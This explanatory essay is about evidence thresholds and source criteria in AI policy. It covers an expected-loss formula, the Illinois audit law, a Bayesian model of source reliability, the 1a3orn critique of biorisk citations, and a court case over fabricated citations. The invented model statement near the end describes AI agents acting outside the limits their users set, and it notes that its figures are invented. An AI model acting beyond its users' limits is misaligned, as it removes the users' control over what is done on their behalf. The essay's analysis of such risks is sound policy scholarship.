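In July 2025 *Science* published a paper by 20 scholars, led by Rishi Bommasani, who had also led the 2024 statement and been a lead writer of the California report. In an interview about the paper, Stanford HAI's *Top Scholars Call for Evidence-Based Approach to AI Policy* (2025), he said that good policy should reflect scientific understanding and that the first difficulty is agreeing on what counts as credible evidence. Health officials may expect randomised trials, while economic officials accept forecasts.

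The argument for requiring strong evidence is that legislators who don't understand a risk may regulate the wrong thing and hold back useful work. But Bommasani wants policy to help produce evidence faster rather than wait for it, "to avoid being paralyzed" by a shortage. Companies could disclose more about how they reduce risks, let outsiders test models before release, and publish the results along with how much time and access the testers had. The law would protect researchers who test models in good faith.

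In a February 2025 paper, Casper and colleagues start from the same lack of evidence and argue that setting a high bar for it can prolong the shortage. Existing evidence is skewed towards harms that are easy to measure and have happened before. The space shuttle Challenger, for example, flew nine successful missions before it broke apart on its tenth in 1986. By the usual 95% standard, nine successes are compatible with a failure rate as high as 28% per flight, so the clean record was weak evidence that the shuttle was safe.

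Companies also have a reason not to write dangers down. Casper and colleagues quote legal advice warning firms that if an engineer points out a possible design fault in an internal email, an opposing lawyer could later use that email in court. A government that waits for such documents may not get them, because companies may have learned not to create them.

Casper and colleagues base their solution on a distinction between substantive regulation, which limits what a developer can do with a system, and process regulation, which limits how the developer goes about it. For example, banning a food ingredient is substantive regulation, while requiring a nutrition label is process regulation. They accept that limited scientific understanding can be a legitimate reason to postpone a substantive rule, but argue that it is a reason to go ahead with a process rule.

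The two groups disagree less than this suggests. Both would demand more evidence for a ban than for a disclosure rule, and both want more transparency, outside testing and reporting of harm after release. Bommasani also concedes in the interview that people have used demands for evidence to obstruct regulation.

They differ more over whether to compel companies. Bommasani speaks of companies that "could be incentivized" to admit outside testers, whereas most of the 15 goals in the February paper are requirements governments could impose on developers. They also differ over which companies the rules should cover. The 2024 statement found no solid evidence behind the computing-power thresholds in existing rules and called for more rigorous study. Casper and colleagues reply that if a government sets the threshold for a registration rule in the wrong place, a few companies fill in unnecessary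 forms. That reply is good for registration but weaker for annual audits, because they are expensive.

### Tobacco and fossil fuels

Casper and colleagues also argue from history that industries have called for more evidence in order to delay regulation. The California report describes the tobacco case. By 1954 an American Cancer Society study had found a 52% higher death rate among smokers. That year manufacturers paid for public statements that stressed uncertainty, although their own research confirmed the harm. The US Surgeon General formally linked smoking to lung cancer in 1964. Two years later the first federal rule required only a warning on packets that smoking "may be hazardous to your health". After decades of lawsuits, the largest companies agreed in 1998 to payments estimated at $200 billion to $240 billion over the first 25 years.

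Oil companies behaved similarly. A 1968 report commissioned by the American Petroleum Institute linked rising carbon dioxide to melting ice caps and rising seas. ExxonMobil's researchers later modelled global warming well, while the company publicly called such projections speculative.

Casper and colleagues show the resemblance by printing three unlabelled quotations and asking readers to guess their subjects. One is from a doctor who testified to Congress about tobacco in 1965, one is from a 1990 paper against action on climate change, and one is from a letter about SB 1047 by Lofgren and other members of Congress. The wording is strikingly similar, but that doesn't mean the evidence was equally strong. The doctor was speaking a year after the Surgeon General's report on smoking. In Lofgren's own letter of 7 August, the same remark about "current evidence" concerns open-source models, and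 she follows it with a report from a federal agency that had just studied them and advised against restrictions.

In both historical cases the companies had good evidence and disputed or withheld it. By 1965 anyone who had read the published studies could have thought it very likely that smoking caused lung cancer, and that would have been enough to meet almost any threshold for action. These precedents strongly support giving regulators access to companies' internal research, but they offer less support for acting on a risk that nobody has yet been able to demonstrate.

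The California report expressly avoids attributing the motives of tobacco and oil companies to AI developers. In *Smokescreen*, Hiscott (2025) supports the tobacco comparison but notes another limit to it: some leaders of AI companies publicise the dangers of their own products. She offers the cynical explanation that they may want regulators to depend on them for advice.

### Calculating the threshold

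A simple calculation shows why a disclosure rule needs less evidence than a ban. Let p be the probability of the harm, L the loss if it happens, C the cost of the rule, and e the share of the loss that the rule prevents.

1. Without the rule, the expected loss is p × L.
2. With the rule, society pays C for certain and still expects to lose p × (1 − e) × L.
3. The rule is worth having if C + p(1 − e)L is less than pL. This simplifies to p > C / (e × L).

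The right-hand side is the evidence threshold. The formula works only if costs and losses are in the same units and cover the same period. It also treats one loss of 40 as being as bad as 40 losses of 1, which some people would dispute when the loss is a catastrophe.

Suppose a possible loss is 40. A costly rule, such as a ban on certain uses, costs 10 and prevents half the loss, so its threshold is 10 / (0.5 × 40), or 0.5. A cheap rule, such as a reporting duty, costs 0.5 and prevents a quarter of the loss, so its threshold is 0.5 / (0.25 × 40), or 0.05. The table shows each rule's expected benefit minus its cost.

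| Probability of harm | Costly rule | Cheap rule |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | −9.6 | −0.3 |
| 20% | −6.0 | +1.5 |
| 60% | +2.0 | +5.5 |
| 98% | +9.6 | +9.3 |

At 20%, the two officials could both be right if one is thinking of the cheap rule and the other of the costly one. They could also disagree about the loss. If one of them expects a loss of 120, the threshold for the costly rule falls to about 17%, and that official should support it.

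A rule can pass its threshold without being the best choice. At a probability of 60%, both rules are better than no rule, but a government that could adopt only one should prefer the cheap rule unless the probability exceeds 95%. Adopting the cheap rule also makes the costly one harder to justify. If the cheap rule has already reduced the possible loss to 30, a costly rule that prevents half of the remaining loss saves 15, and its threshold rises from 50% to about 67%.

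Transformer and Lofgren differed on how heavy a burden SB 1047 would impose. A Transformer commentary written soon after the veto described the bill as making companies write and follow safety plans without dictating what the plans should contain, which would be a fairly light burden. Lofgren thought the bill would drive open-source models off the market, which would be a heavy one. The two could have reached opposite conclusions about the bill even if they agreed exactly on the probability of a catastrophe.

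The threshold applies to a probability, and a grade for the quality of evidence is something else. "Low certainty" in GRADE doesn't mean that a harm is improbable. Weak sources can leave an analyst at 20%, which is enough for the cheap rule, and strong ones can bring the figure down to 1%, which isn't enough for either. (How far a source should move the probability depends on its reliability.)

### Objections to the threshold

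The formula's most obvious weakness is that a large enough imagined loss can justify anything. If the loss is 4 million instead of 40, the threshold for the costly rule drops to 0.0005%, and hardly anyone can prove that a disaster is less likely than that.

The estimate of e, the share of the loss that a rule would prevent, also needs evidence. An analyst who can't describe how a disaster would happen has no basis for claiming that a rule would prevent half of it. Opponents can also imagine enormous costs, such as a cure that the rule delays by ten years, and then the result depends on which side imagines the larger loss. The size of the loss therefore needs the same support from sources as the probability, and the analyst should publish the threshold for several sizes of loss.

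The Illinois law defines catastrophic risk as beginning at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Taking the dollar figure as a starting point, suppose a rule costs $20 million a year and would prevent a tenth of a $1 billion loss. The rule breaks even if the chance of that loss is 20% a year. For a $100 billion loss, it breaks even at 0.2%, so the case for the rule depends on the larger disaster.

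Some critics reject the probabilities themselves. Casper and colleagues quote the Princeton researchers Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who consider estimates of the risk from artificial general intelligence meaningless because "we have no past data to calibrate our predictions". This is a good reason to distrust a figure as precise as 13.7%, but to use the formula, an analyst only has to decide whether the probability is above or below the threshold. If defensible estimates run from 10% to 40%, the cheap rule passes and the costly one fails at every estimate in that range. If they run from 1% to 40%, the formula can't show whether to adopt the cheap rule. Declining to estimate doesn't avoid the choice, because a government that leaves things as they are is acting as though the probability were below the threshold.

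Costs are uncertain too. Lofgren pointed out that Meta had recently held back advanced models from Europe because of the rules there. The formula can account for such surprises by using the expected cost. If the cheap rule has a 90% chance of costing 0.5 and a 10% chance of costing 8, its expected cost is 1.25 and its threshold rises from 5% to 12.5%.

Casper and colleagues answer the complaint about burdens by noting that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have already promised to take the most demanding steps on their list. This reply is weaker than it looks because, if the companies would keep their promises anyway, the rule burdens them little but also prevents little, and the amount of evidence needed to justify it may hardly change. The reply is stronger when combined with Wiener's argument that nobody can enforce a voluntary commitment. Transformer cited reports of rushed safety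 testing at OpenAI as an example. But if companies are likely to break their promises, making them comply will place a real burden on them.

Opponents of early regulation also argue that governments seldom loosen rules and that small rules lead to bigger ones. Suppose there is a 30% chance that the cheap rule leads a government to adopt the costly one for no good reason. That adds 3 to the expected cost and raises the threshold from 5% to 35%. Casper and colleagues reply that stricter rules would follow only if the new information persuaded policymakers. Their reply assumes that policymakers interpret the information well. An expiry date is a more dependable safeguard because the legislature has to decide again whether to keep the rule.

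The absence of a rule can be just as hard to reverse. The California report describes how the internet's designers built it for a small community whose members trusted each other. In 1988 a student's program spread out of control and reached 5 to 10% of all connected machines within a day. The design's weaknesses remained because too much already depended on it. A weak rule can also block a stronger one, as when mild federal tobacco regulation overrode tougher state efforts.

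Agreeing on a threshold in advance can stop either side from moving it later. The 2024 statement proposed a blueprint that would match possible developments, such as a specific dangerous capability, to policy responses. Transformer noted that this was similar to "if-then commitments", in which a developer or government promises to have protection Y in place if a model can do X. People who disagree about whether a model will ever help an amateur make a biological weapon can still agree on what to do if one does. However, Transformer thought it was too early to write particular triggers into law, because nobody knew enough about which capabilities to look for or how to test for them.

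### Rules that produce evidence

An audit can be worth paying for if its result might change a decision, even though it doesn't prevent an accident by itself. In the earlier example of a 20% risk of losing 40, suppose the costly rule is the only one available. The government would not adopt it, since 20% is below the threshold of 50%. But suppose an audit could reveal with certainty whether the harm is coming. One time in five it would give a warning, and the government would spend 10 on the rule to save 20, a net gain of 10. The average gain is therefore 2, so the audit is worth having if it costs less than that.

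Real audits make mistakes. If this one detects 70% of real dangers and raises a false alarm in 10% of safe cases, its value falls to 0.6. If the false alarm rate is 20% instead, a warning raises the estimated probability of harm to only about 47%, which is still below the threshold. The government would do nothing, and the money spent on the audit would be wasted.

Illinois was the first American state to require such audits. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) set out the law's terms for clients of the law firm Skadden in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*. The law applies to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. From 2028, each developer must hire an independent auditor every year to check whether it has complied with the law and whether its internal controls work. The audit report must explain every failure to comply.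 The developer must send the report to the state's attorney general and emergency management agency, and publish a redacted copy, within 30 days of receiving it. Developers must also report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California.

Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) presents the legislation as a move from companies' own disclosures to independent verification. In February 2025, Casper and colleagues found that none of the seven jurisdictions they compared fully required independent risk assessments.

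Under the text passed by the Illinois General Assembly, an auditor checks whether a developer complies with its obligations, but much of what the auditor checks against is a safety framework the developer writes for itself. A company could set a lax limit for dangerous capabilities, stay within it, and pass the audit. The developer also hires the auditor. The penalty for skipping an audit is at most $1 million for a first violation, which is 0.2% of revenue for the smallest company covered.

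The European Commission has a more targeted power. Under Article 91 of the EU's AI Act, it can ask the provider of a general-purpose AI model for its technical documentation and any other information needed to check compliance. The request must state its purpose and set a deadline. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine a provider that refuses, or that supplies incorrect or misleading information, up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

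The Commission can use an information request to ask directly about whatever would change a decision, such as how many test runs produced a reported failure rate of 0%. But someone there has to know what to ask, and the answers are largely confidential. Illinois's audits happen whether or not anyone suspects a problem, and outside analysts will be able to read at least part of the results.

### A business deciding whether to deploy a system

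The same formula works for a company, which can treat not deploying as one possible precaution. Suppose a retailer expects a chatbot that handles refunds to add $200,000 to its annual profit, and a serious failure would cost $1 million. Not deploying the chatbot gives up the $200,000 and prevents the whole $1 million loss, so its threshold is 20%. Having staff review the larger refunds costs $30,000 and prevents 60% of that loss, so its threshold is 5%.

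If the chance of a serious failure is 10% a year, the retailer can expect to gain $100,000 without staff review of refunds and $130,000 with it. With the review, the chatbot remains profitable on average until the chance of failure reaches 42.5% a year. As with the two government rules, the cheap precaution makes the costly one harder to justify.

The manager therefore doesn't need a precise estimate. Any estimate between 5% and 42.5% leads to the same decision, which is to deploy the chatbot with the review. A vendor's claim that the risk is only 1% deserves close checking, because accepting it would lead the manager to drop the review. An article that puts the risk at 15% instead of 10% doesn't change the decision, however good or bad its sources are.

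The retailer may still set its threshold too high if it counts only its own losses. Suppose half of the $1 million would fall on customers who could never recover it. The retailer would then put the threshold for the review at 10% and, with a 7% risk, would skip it, even though the review is worth its cost once customers' losses are included. A regulator looking at the same sources would have good reason to require the review.

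Businesses can also gather evidence, usually by running a pilot. A month without a serious failure is weak evidence that a system is reliable, because even a system with a 42.5% chance of a serious failure within a year would get through a month without one about 95% of the time. The manager will learn more by having staff review every refund during the pilot and count the small mistakes, which are common enough to measure in a month.

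## What a conclusion loses when source criteria are not stated

An evidence threshold is useful only if the reader can tell whether the probability is above or below it. Regulators and managers usually take that probability from a policy paper, so they depend on sources that somebody else chose. If the paper doesn't state how those sources were chosen, they lose much of their basis for judging whether the threshold has been met.

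When a paper doesn't state its source criteria, the most serious loss is that readers can't see what was left out. A paper that cites three studies for a claim looks the same whether its authors found only those three or found ten and dropped the seven that disagreed. Readers also can't tell how much weight each of the three deserves.

If a paper doesn't state its criteria for choosing sources, another team can't repeat the selection. If that team studies the same question and reaches a different conclusion, nobody can tell whether the two teams judged the same evidence differently or read different things. Nobody can update the paper, either. When a university disowns a preprint, as MIT did with the study of materials scientists, readers have to guess whether the paper's conclusion depended on it. They also have to guess whether the authors would have included a new trial that came out later.

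A regulator probably suffers most from hidden omissions, because opponents of a rule will find the missing studies and produce them in court. A business may suffer more from the difficulty of updating the conclusion, because the product it is buying may change within months.

### A model of partly reliable sources

In *Bayesian Epistemology* (2003), the philosophers Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann model what a reader should believe after hearing from sources that may or may not be reliable. A simple version has four steps:

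1. With probability r, a source is reliable, and it then asserts the claim only if the claim is true.
2. Otherwise, the source takes no notice of the truth and asserts the claim with probability a.
3. The source therefore asserts a true claim with probability r + (1 − r)a, and a false one with probability (1 − r)a.
4. The ratio of the two, [r + (1 − r)a] / [(1 − r)a], is the likelihood ratio. The reader multiplies the odds on the claim by this number for each independent source that asserts it.

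Suppose a reader starts with a 10% probability, or odds of 1 to 9, that a certain kind of AI system will cause a serious accident. If r and a are both 0.5, the likelihood ratio is 0.75 / 0.25, or 3. One source raises the odds to 3 to 9, or 25%. Three independent sources raise them to 27 to 9, or 75%. But if all three repeat the same experiment, they count as one source, and the reader's probability should stay at 25%.

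In the earlier example, the costly rule needed a probability of at least 50% and the cheap rule at least 5%. The cheap rule passes whether or not the sources are independent, and it would pass with no sources at all, since the reader started at 10%. The costly rule passes only if the sources are independent. With the costs and losses used in that example, a government that adopts the costly rule gains 5 on average if the probability is 75% and loses 5 on average if it is 25%.

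Whether to adopt a cheap rule can also depend on the sources if the harm seems less likely to begin with. A reader who starts at 1% reaches about 3% with one source, which is below the 5% threshold, and about 21% with three independent sources, which is above it.

When a report doesn't state its source criteria, readers often can't tell whether its sources share an origin. Suppose a reader gives a claim a 10% probability before seeing three sources that support it. The sources would raise that to 75% if they were independent, but only to 25% if they shared an origin. If the reader thinks the two cases are equally likely before seeing that the sources agree, the claim's probability is 33%. This is below the 50% midpoint because three sources are more likely to agree when they copy one another. If a costly rule is justified only when the claim is more likely than not, it stops being justified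 once the chance of a common origin exceeds about 16%.

Omitting sources can do as much damage. With the same numbers, a source is three times as likely to deny a false claim as a true one, so each independent denial divides the odds that the claim is true by 3. An analyst who finds three sources for the claim and two against it should put its probability at 25%, but a reader who sees only the three will put it at 75%.

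The table shows how the result changes with r when a stays at 0.5.

| Chance that each source is reliable | One source, or three with a common origin | Three independent sources |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 14% | 27% |
| 50% | 25% | 75% |
| 80% | 50% | 99% |

If a paper says nothing about how reliable or how separate its sources are, three citations could justify any figure from 14% to 99%.

The value of a also matters because it can represent a conflict of interest. A company that would call its product safe regardless of the facts has a high a for that claim. With r at 0.5 and a at 0.9, three independent sources of this kind raise the reader's confidence in the claim only to 51%. If a is 0.1, meaning that unreliable sources would seldom make the claim, three sources raise it to 99%.

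The model simplifies a great deal. It treats each source as either perfectly reliable or indifferent to the truth, but good laboratories make mistakes and biased companies still know things. Sources that repeat a figure sometimes check it first, which adds a little evidence. The model also treats claims as true or false, though many claims in AI policy are matters of degree. Nobody has measured r or a for system cards or forum posts, so the percentages illustrate the reasoning and are not estimates of any real risk.

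In the model, a surprising claim should make the reader doubt its source. After a single source makes the 10% claim, the probability that this source is reliable falls from 50% to about 17%. If two other independent sources make the same claim, that probability returns to 50%. A fixed label such as "credible" can't reflect these changes, because how far to trust a source depends partly on what it claims and on whether other independent sources report the same thing.

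### The biological-risk citations in a 2023 policy paper

A 2023 dispute shows the same problems in a real paper. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, argued that some powerful models may be too dangerous to release for anyone to download and modify. One reason was that they might help people make biological weapons. For *Propaganda or Science* (2023), the pseudonymous writer 1a3orn followed every citation on biological risk they could find in the paper.

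1a3orn looked for sources showing that a language model gives people information they couldn't easily get from the internet or a textbook. A source should also show that a lack of this information is what stops people from making weapons, since the real obstacle might be equipment or practical skill.

None of the citations did both. Some were background papers on AI in chemistry, in which experts had built specialised tools for the model to use. Others were company documents. Anthropic, for instance, reported that experts spent more than 150 hours testing its models, and concluded that models without safeguards could help an attacker work faster than with the internet alone. It called the effect "likely small today" but growing. It did not publish the data, so outsiders couldn't check how it reached that judgement.

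The paper also cited two pieces of research. One was an essay that reported no experiment and left open whether chatbots teach such topics better than a search engine. The other was an experiment in which three groups of students without graduate training in science questioned chatbots about how someone might cause a pandemic. It had no control group using only a search engine, so it could not show whether the chatbots made any difference.

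Much of the remaining support relied on that experiment. The essay cited it, as did a biosecurity meeting statement that the policy paper cited elsewhere, so the three documents were not independent evidence.

Independence wouldn't have helped much here. Chatbots that merely repeated what a search engine finds would have produced much the same result, so the result was about equally likely whether or not chatbots add to the danger. Its likelihood ratio for the claim that they do is close to 1, and three such experiments would leave a reader who thought the claim 10% likely still near 10%. Anthropic's statement did have a separate origin, but readers could only guess at its reliability.

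1a3orn also found that one foundation, Open Philanthropy, had funded most of the organisations involved, including the policy paper's publisher and the group behind the experiment. 1a3orn puts the total at tens of millions of dollars or more, although the grants itemised in the post come to about $11 million. 1a3orn suggests that the foundation may have paid for honest research that happened to lack control groups, or may have wanted footnotes for a policy it already favoured.

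Shared funding can't settle which side is right. The main paper that 1a3orn cited on the other side argues that knowledge is not the chief obstacle to making a weapon. A commenter pointed out that Open Philanthropy had also funded the institute whose researcher wrote it. Another commenter, who worked for an organisation funded by Open Philanthropy, could recall only one project that the foundation had asked for.

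### The replies

A researcher on a second, similar experiment, which came out while 1a3orn was writing, replied in the comments. The researcher agreed that a control group using Google would have made the study much more rigorous, and said the team had considered one but decided against it. He or she also accepted that the study did not show that current open models significantly increase the risk from non-experts.

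But the author maintained that the main claim concerned future models. On this view, a model can be useful even if every fact it gives is already in print, because, like a cheap tutor, it can explain a difficult idea or suggest why an experiment failed. The author asked whether sceptics would bet that language models would have almost no effect on biological research over the next three to ten years. The author argued that anyone who wouldn't take that bet needs to explain why weapons research should be different.

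This argument is reasonable, but it is a forecast, and the experiment adds little to it. 1a3orn made a similar complaint about the second paper, which tested current models but drew its conclusion about future ones.

Other commenters corrected 1a3orn's description of the policy paper as arguing for a ban on powerful open models. A footnote in the paper states that it does not claim existing models are already too risky, and that developers should assess the risks before they release a model. 1a3orn conceded that the post should have paid more attention to the difference between current and future models, but replied that the paper made factual claims about the distant future and policy proposals for the present.

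1a3orn had also treated the policy paper as typical of the field because four policy specialists had praised it. A commenter noticed that all four were its co-authors. Readers could find this mistake because 1a3orn had linked to the praise and explained why the post examined that paper. They could not have checked the reason for the choice if the post had left it out.

A stated rule would have helped the policy paper too. Suppose the paper had stated that it would count only studies with a comparison group as evidence for any claim that AI adds to what the internet offers. None of its sources met that standard, so the paper would have had to tell readers that this part of the argument rested on expert judgement about future models. That judgement could still have supported a cheap measure such as a risk assessment before release, but it would have been a weak basis for a ban.

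### What later trials added

Researchers soon ran the comparisons that were missing in 2023. RAND's *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (2024) compared teams that had a language model and the internet with teams that had only the internet. Expert judges found no statistically significant difference between the two groups' plans. OpenAI ran a similar test with 100 participants. Those with GPT-4 did slightly better, but chance could explain the difference.

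Newer models gave a different result. Anthropic's May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 reported a trial in which people with the model scored 63% on a planning task, compared with 25% for people who had only the internet. The groups were small and Anthropic ran the trial, but the trial had the control group 1a3orn had asked for. It is fairly good evidence that a model can give people help that the internet doesn't.

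Whether a lack of that information holds people back is a separate question. The 2025 novice laboratory trial came closer to testing it and found no clear effect on success. By then, half of the argument about future models had better support, while 1a3orn's doubts about the other half still had some force. An analyst who had included both questions in the source criteria in 2023 could have placed each trial under the question it addressed as it appeared.

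### Evidence that is unsafe to publish

Another commenter, who worked for the group behind the experiments, thought the review had missed that people who study biological risks often have evidence they believe would be dangerous to share, so their public papers may look weaker than their actual reasons. The commenter also admitted that if someone misreads a secret example, nobody outside can point out the mistake.

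1a3orn replied that an organisation that wants a law passed because of secret information has to be "absolutely above reproach" in its reasoning, funding and published evidence, and that it should pay people who disagree with it to examine the case.

An organisation that keeps dangerous details secret can usually still disclose whether a study had a control group, how many people took part, who ran it and who has seen the full results, without helping anyone to cause harm. It can also state what it would conclude from the public evidence alone. If that evidence is enough to support the proposed rule, readers needn't rely on the secret part.

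If it isn't enough, an outside reviewer with access can raise the reader's estimate of r, but only if the organisation didn't pick a friendly reviewer. Letting critics nominate one of the reviewers would help. A policy paper should list such evidence separately. If it uses a general phrase like "according to experts" instead, readers can't tell how much of the conclusion they have to take on trust.

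### A court with a standard to apply

Readers can judge a conclusion much better when someone has set the standard of evidence in advance, as in *Hennepin County v. HHS*, a health case from August 2026.

Since 2010 Congress has funded local programmes to prevent teenage pregnancy. The law reserves three-quarters of the grant money for repeating programmes "proven effective through rigorous evaluation", and the rest for developing and testing new ones. In June 2026 the Department of Health and Human Services issued notices that required all applicants to teach "body literacy", which it defined as understanding how a healthy body functions. Two counties and two non-profits challenged the policy in court.

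According to Education Week (2026), HHS's lawyers called the lawsuit premature because the department had not yet awarded any grants. HHS also argued that Congress had left the policy to its discretion, so a court could not review it. American courts accept that argument when a law gives them "no meaningful standard" for judging an agency's actions. In one earlier case, a court could not review how the agriculture secretary had divided money for dairy farmers, because Congress had told the secretary to help them in whatever manner the secretary thought appropriate.

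In the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2026), Judge Christopher Cooper rejected the argument because the grants law contains "clear benchmarks" against which he could compare the notices. HHS itself had written of a "near absence" of standards for teaching body literacy anywhere in the country. On the evidence before him, no existing programme centred on body literacy, so there was none to repeat.

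A declaration filed for the plaintiffs reported that five of the seven articles cited in the notices could not be found as cited. Two seemed entirely made up, and three had titles like those of real articles in different journals. Cooper called this "a hallmark of AI-generated citations".

The false references were only a small part of the case. Cooper also found that the notices probably ignored evidence on abstinence-only teaching and were too vague to follow. They told applicants to "align" with the department's priorities and to avoid "normalizing" sexual activity among minors, but did not define the banned topics or the test for them. Applicants had to guess what would count, much as readers have to guess what "high-quality sources" means when a report doesn't define it.

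Cooper wrote in the opinion that HHS was free to form its own views about teenage pregnancy, but not to impose unreasonable or unexplained conditions. A stated standard of evidence limits the reasons an agency can give, but lets it choose among the policies those reasons support.

The ruling is also provisional. In *Order on Motion for Preliminary Injunction*, Cooper (2026) barred HHS from carrying out the policy until a final ruling. He found that the plaintiffs would probably succeed in showing that the policy was "arbitrary and capricious", the legal term for a decision without adequate reasons, but did not decide whether it broke the grants law. He relied on the plaintiffs' evidence partly because HHS had not rebutted it.

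Some reports of the case went further than the opinion. The title of HealthDay's *Community Health Grants Spared For Now* (2026) suggests that the plaintiffs kept their existing grants, but Cooper declined to restore the ones HHS had already cancelled. Crosscheck's *The Footnotes Were the New Part* (2026) says at one point that five of the seven references "were not real", although its list correctly separates the two invented articles from the three misattributed ones.

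### What US rules ask of agencies' sources

Federal agencies already had general rules about sources when HHS wrote its notices. The oldest come from the Information Quality Act of 2000, under which the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued its *Guidelines for Ensuring and Maximizing the Quality, Objectivity, Utility, and Integrity* (2002). They require information published by agencies to be accurate, reliable and unbiased, with a higher standard for more important information.

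The OMB guidelines combine two of the views of source criteria. Agencies may generally presume that independently peer-reviewed results are objective, but anyone can overturn that presumption with a persuasive case. OMB added this exception after commenters objected that peer review doesn't show whether others could reproduce an analysis. When an agency organises its own review, reviewers are expected to disclose their funding and any positions they have taken on the subject.

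The rules are stricter for information that will clearly affect important public policies or business decisions. ACUS's *Information Quality Act*, a guide from the federal body that studies administrative procedure, explains that other people must be able to reproduce such an analysis. If the data are confidential, the agency must run especially rigorous checks and document them. It must also disclose its data sources, methods and assumptions "in all cases". Readers need something similar when an AI company or a biosecurity group can't publish its data.

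The newer rules are in Executive Order 14303, which President Trump signed in May 2025 and the Federal Register published as *Restoring Gold Standard Science* (2025). When agencies use scientific information in a decision, their staff must weigh each piece by its quality and relevance, then combine the pieces openly. At a minimum, they should consider study design, fitness for purpose, whether others can replicate the work, peer review, and the transparency and reliability of the data. Agencies must also document uncertainty, release the data and models behind influential findings where the law allows, and hold contractors to the same rules as far as practicable.

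The order's list of source criteria is better than most policy papers offer, but the order doesn't follow its own advice. It states that most researchers in science and technology believe there is a reproducibility crisis, and gives no source.

Both parties make demands of this kind. Tran and colleagues note that the Biden administration committed agencies to evidence-based decisions in a 2021 memorandum, which the Trump administration later withdrew.

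Both sets of rules are hard to enforce from outside an agency. Under the Information Quality Act, people can ask an agency to correct its information and appeal if it refuses, but ACUS describes attempts to get courts to intervene as "uniformly unsuccessful". The executive order leaves alleged violations to a senior appointee inside each agency and gives nobody a right to sue. The order had been in force for a year when HHS published its notices. The plaintiffs could get a judge to examine those references because the grants law set a standard and the Administrative Procedure Act let them sue.

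These rules also bind only agencies and, in part, their contractors. A think tank, company or university that sends a regulator a comment on AI can choose its sources however it likes. If the agency then publishes figures from the comment as its own view, the 2002 guidelines apply to those figures.

### Criteria written after the fact

One objection to stating criteria is that authors can choose the sources they like and write the criteria afterwards. The criteria are then a formality, and may even make a biased selection look rigorous.

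An analyst can choose criteria to fit the sources they already want to keep, but stating the criteria limits which selections are possible. Suppose an analyst has five yes-or-no criteria, such as "reports the number of trials", and can require any combination of them. That allows 32 different rules. Ten sources can be kept or dropped in 1,024 ways, so the rules can produce at most about 3% of the possible selections. To keep one weak system card and drop another, the analyst has to find a rule that separates them, and readers can then ask why that rule makes sense.

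Medicine has more experience with rules of this kind. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined large publicly funded trials of treatments for heart disease. Of 30 trials published before 2000, 17 found a significant benefit on their main outcome. After 2000, when researchers had to register their plans in advance, only two of 25 did. Other things changed over the same period, including the quality of ordinary care, so registration may not explain the whole drop. But such a drop is what we would expect if earlier researchers had often picked their main outcome after seeing the results.

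Registration doesn't stop researchers from changing their plans. For *COMPare* (2019), Goldacre and colleagues checked 67 trials in five leading medical journals against their registered plans, and found discrepancies in 58 that they thought called for a correction letter. The journals published only 23 of the letters. Even so, outsiders could find the changes only because the trial researchers had registered their plans.

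Reporting checklists have a smaller effect. A 2012 Cochrane review by Turner and colleagues compared trials in journals that endorsed CONSORT, the standard checklist for reporting trials, with trials in other journals. Reporting was more complete in the endorsing journals on 25 of 27 measures, but only five of the differences were statistically significant. As with STREAM, fuller reporting doesn't improve the research itself.

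Conflict-of-interest disclosures can lead readers to discount even rigorous research, or can have little effect. In *A Randomized Study of How Physicians Interpret Research Funding Disclosures* (2012), Kesselheim and colleagues showed 269 doctors summaries of invented drug trials. The doctors trusted a trial less when it disclosed industry funding, whether the trial was rigorous or weak. In *Effect of revealing authors' conflicts of interests in peer review* (2019), John and colleagues found that reviewers for a medical journal gave papers about the same ratings whether or not they saw the authors' disclosures.

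If a report only discloses that a source has a stake in the result, readers have to decide how much that matters, and they may discount the source too much or not at all. Analysts can help by calculating the result both with and without such sources. They can address the suspicion that they chose their criteria to fit the conclusion by publishing dated criteria before they search and listing any later changes. Analysts who didn't do this can still admit that they wrote the criteria afterwards, and list the sources they rejected so that readers can apply different criteria.

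### A model statement

The statement below is for an imaginary paper addressed to regulators, and all its figures are invented.

> We asked how often AI agents now on sale act outside the limits their users set. We wrote our source criteria on 20 February 2026 and searched Google Scholar, arXiv and five developers' websites on 2 March. Appendix A gives the search terms and two later changes to the criteria. We admitted any document, reviewed or not, that reported the model version, the number of trials and the safeguards in use, and we used news articles only to find original sources. Of 64 documents, 23 met the criteria, and Appendix B gives the reason for excluding each of the other 41. The 23 documents rest on 14 separate sets of tests, and we counted each set once. Developers ran nine of them, and leaving those nine out raises our estimate from 4% to 7% of runs. We would make the same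 recommendation at either figure, but would withdraw it if new tests put the rate below 1%. Three sets of tests point the other way, and we discuss them in section 3. One developer showed us results that it will not publish, and we gave them no weight. One of us screened all the documents, and a colleague who screened 20 of them again disagreed about three. A foundation that campaigns for AI regulation paid for this work.

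The statement of source criteria takes about 200 words, and most of the work is in the appendices, which careful analysts will largely have compiled anyway. The list of 41 rejected documents lets readers look for missing evidence. Stating that the 23 documents rest on 14 sets of tests keeps readers from counting each document as a separate finding. With the search terms and dates, another team can repeat the search or extend it to the following year. The statement's last sentence links the sources to a threshold, so a regulator who reads about a new test can tell whether it matters.

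A two-page briefing for managers has no room for all this, but it could say, "This estimate comes from 14 sets of tests, nine of them run by companies that sell the systems. Without those nine, the estimate would be 7% instead of 4%." A manager whose threshold is 5% would know to look more closely at who ran the tests.
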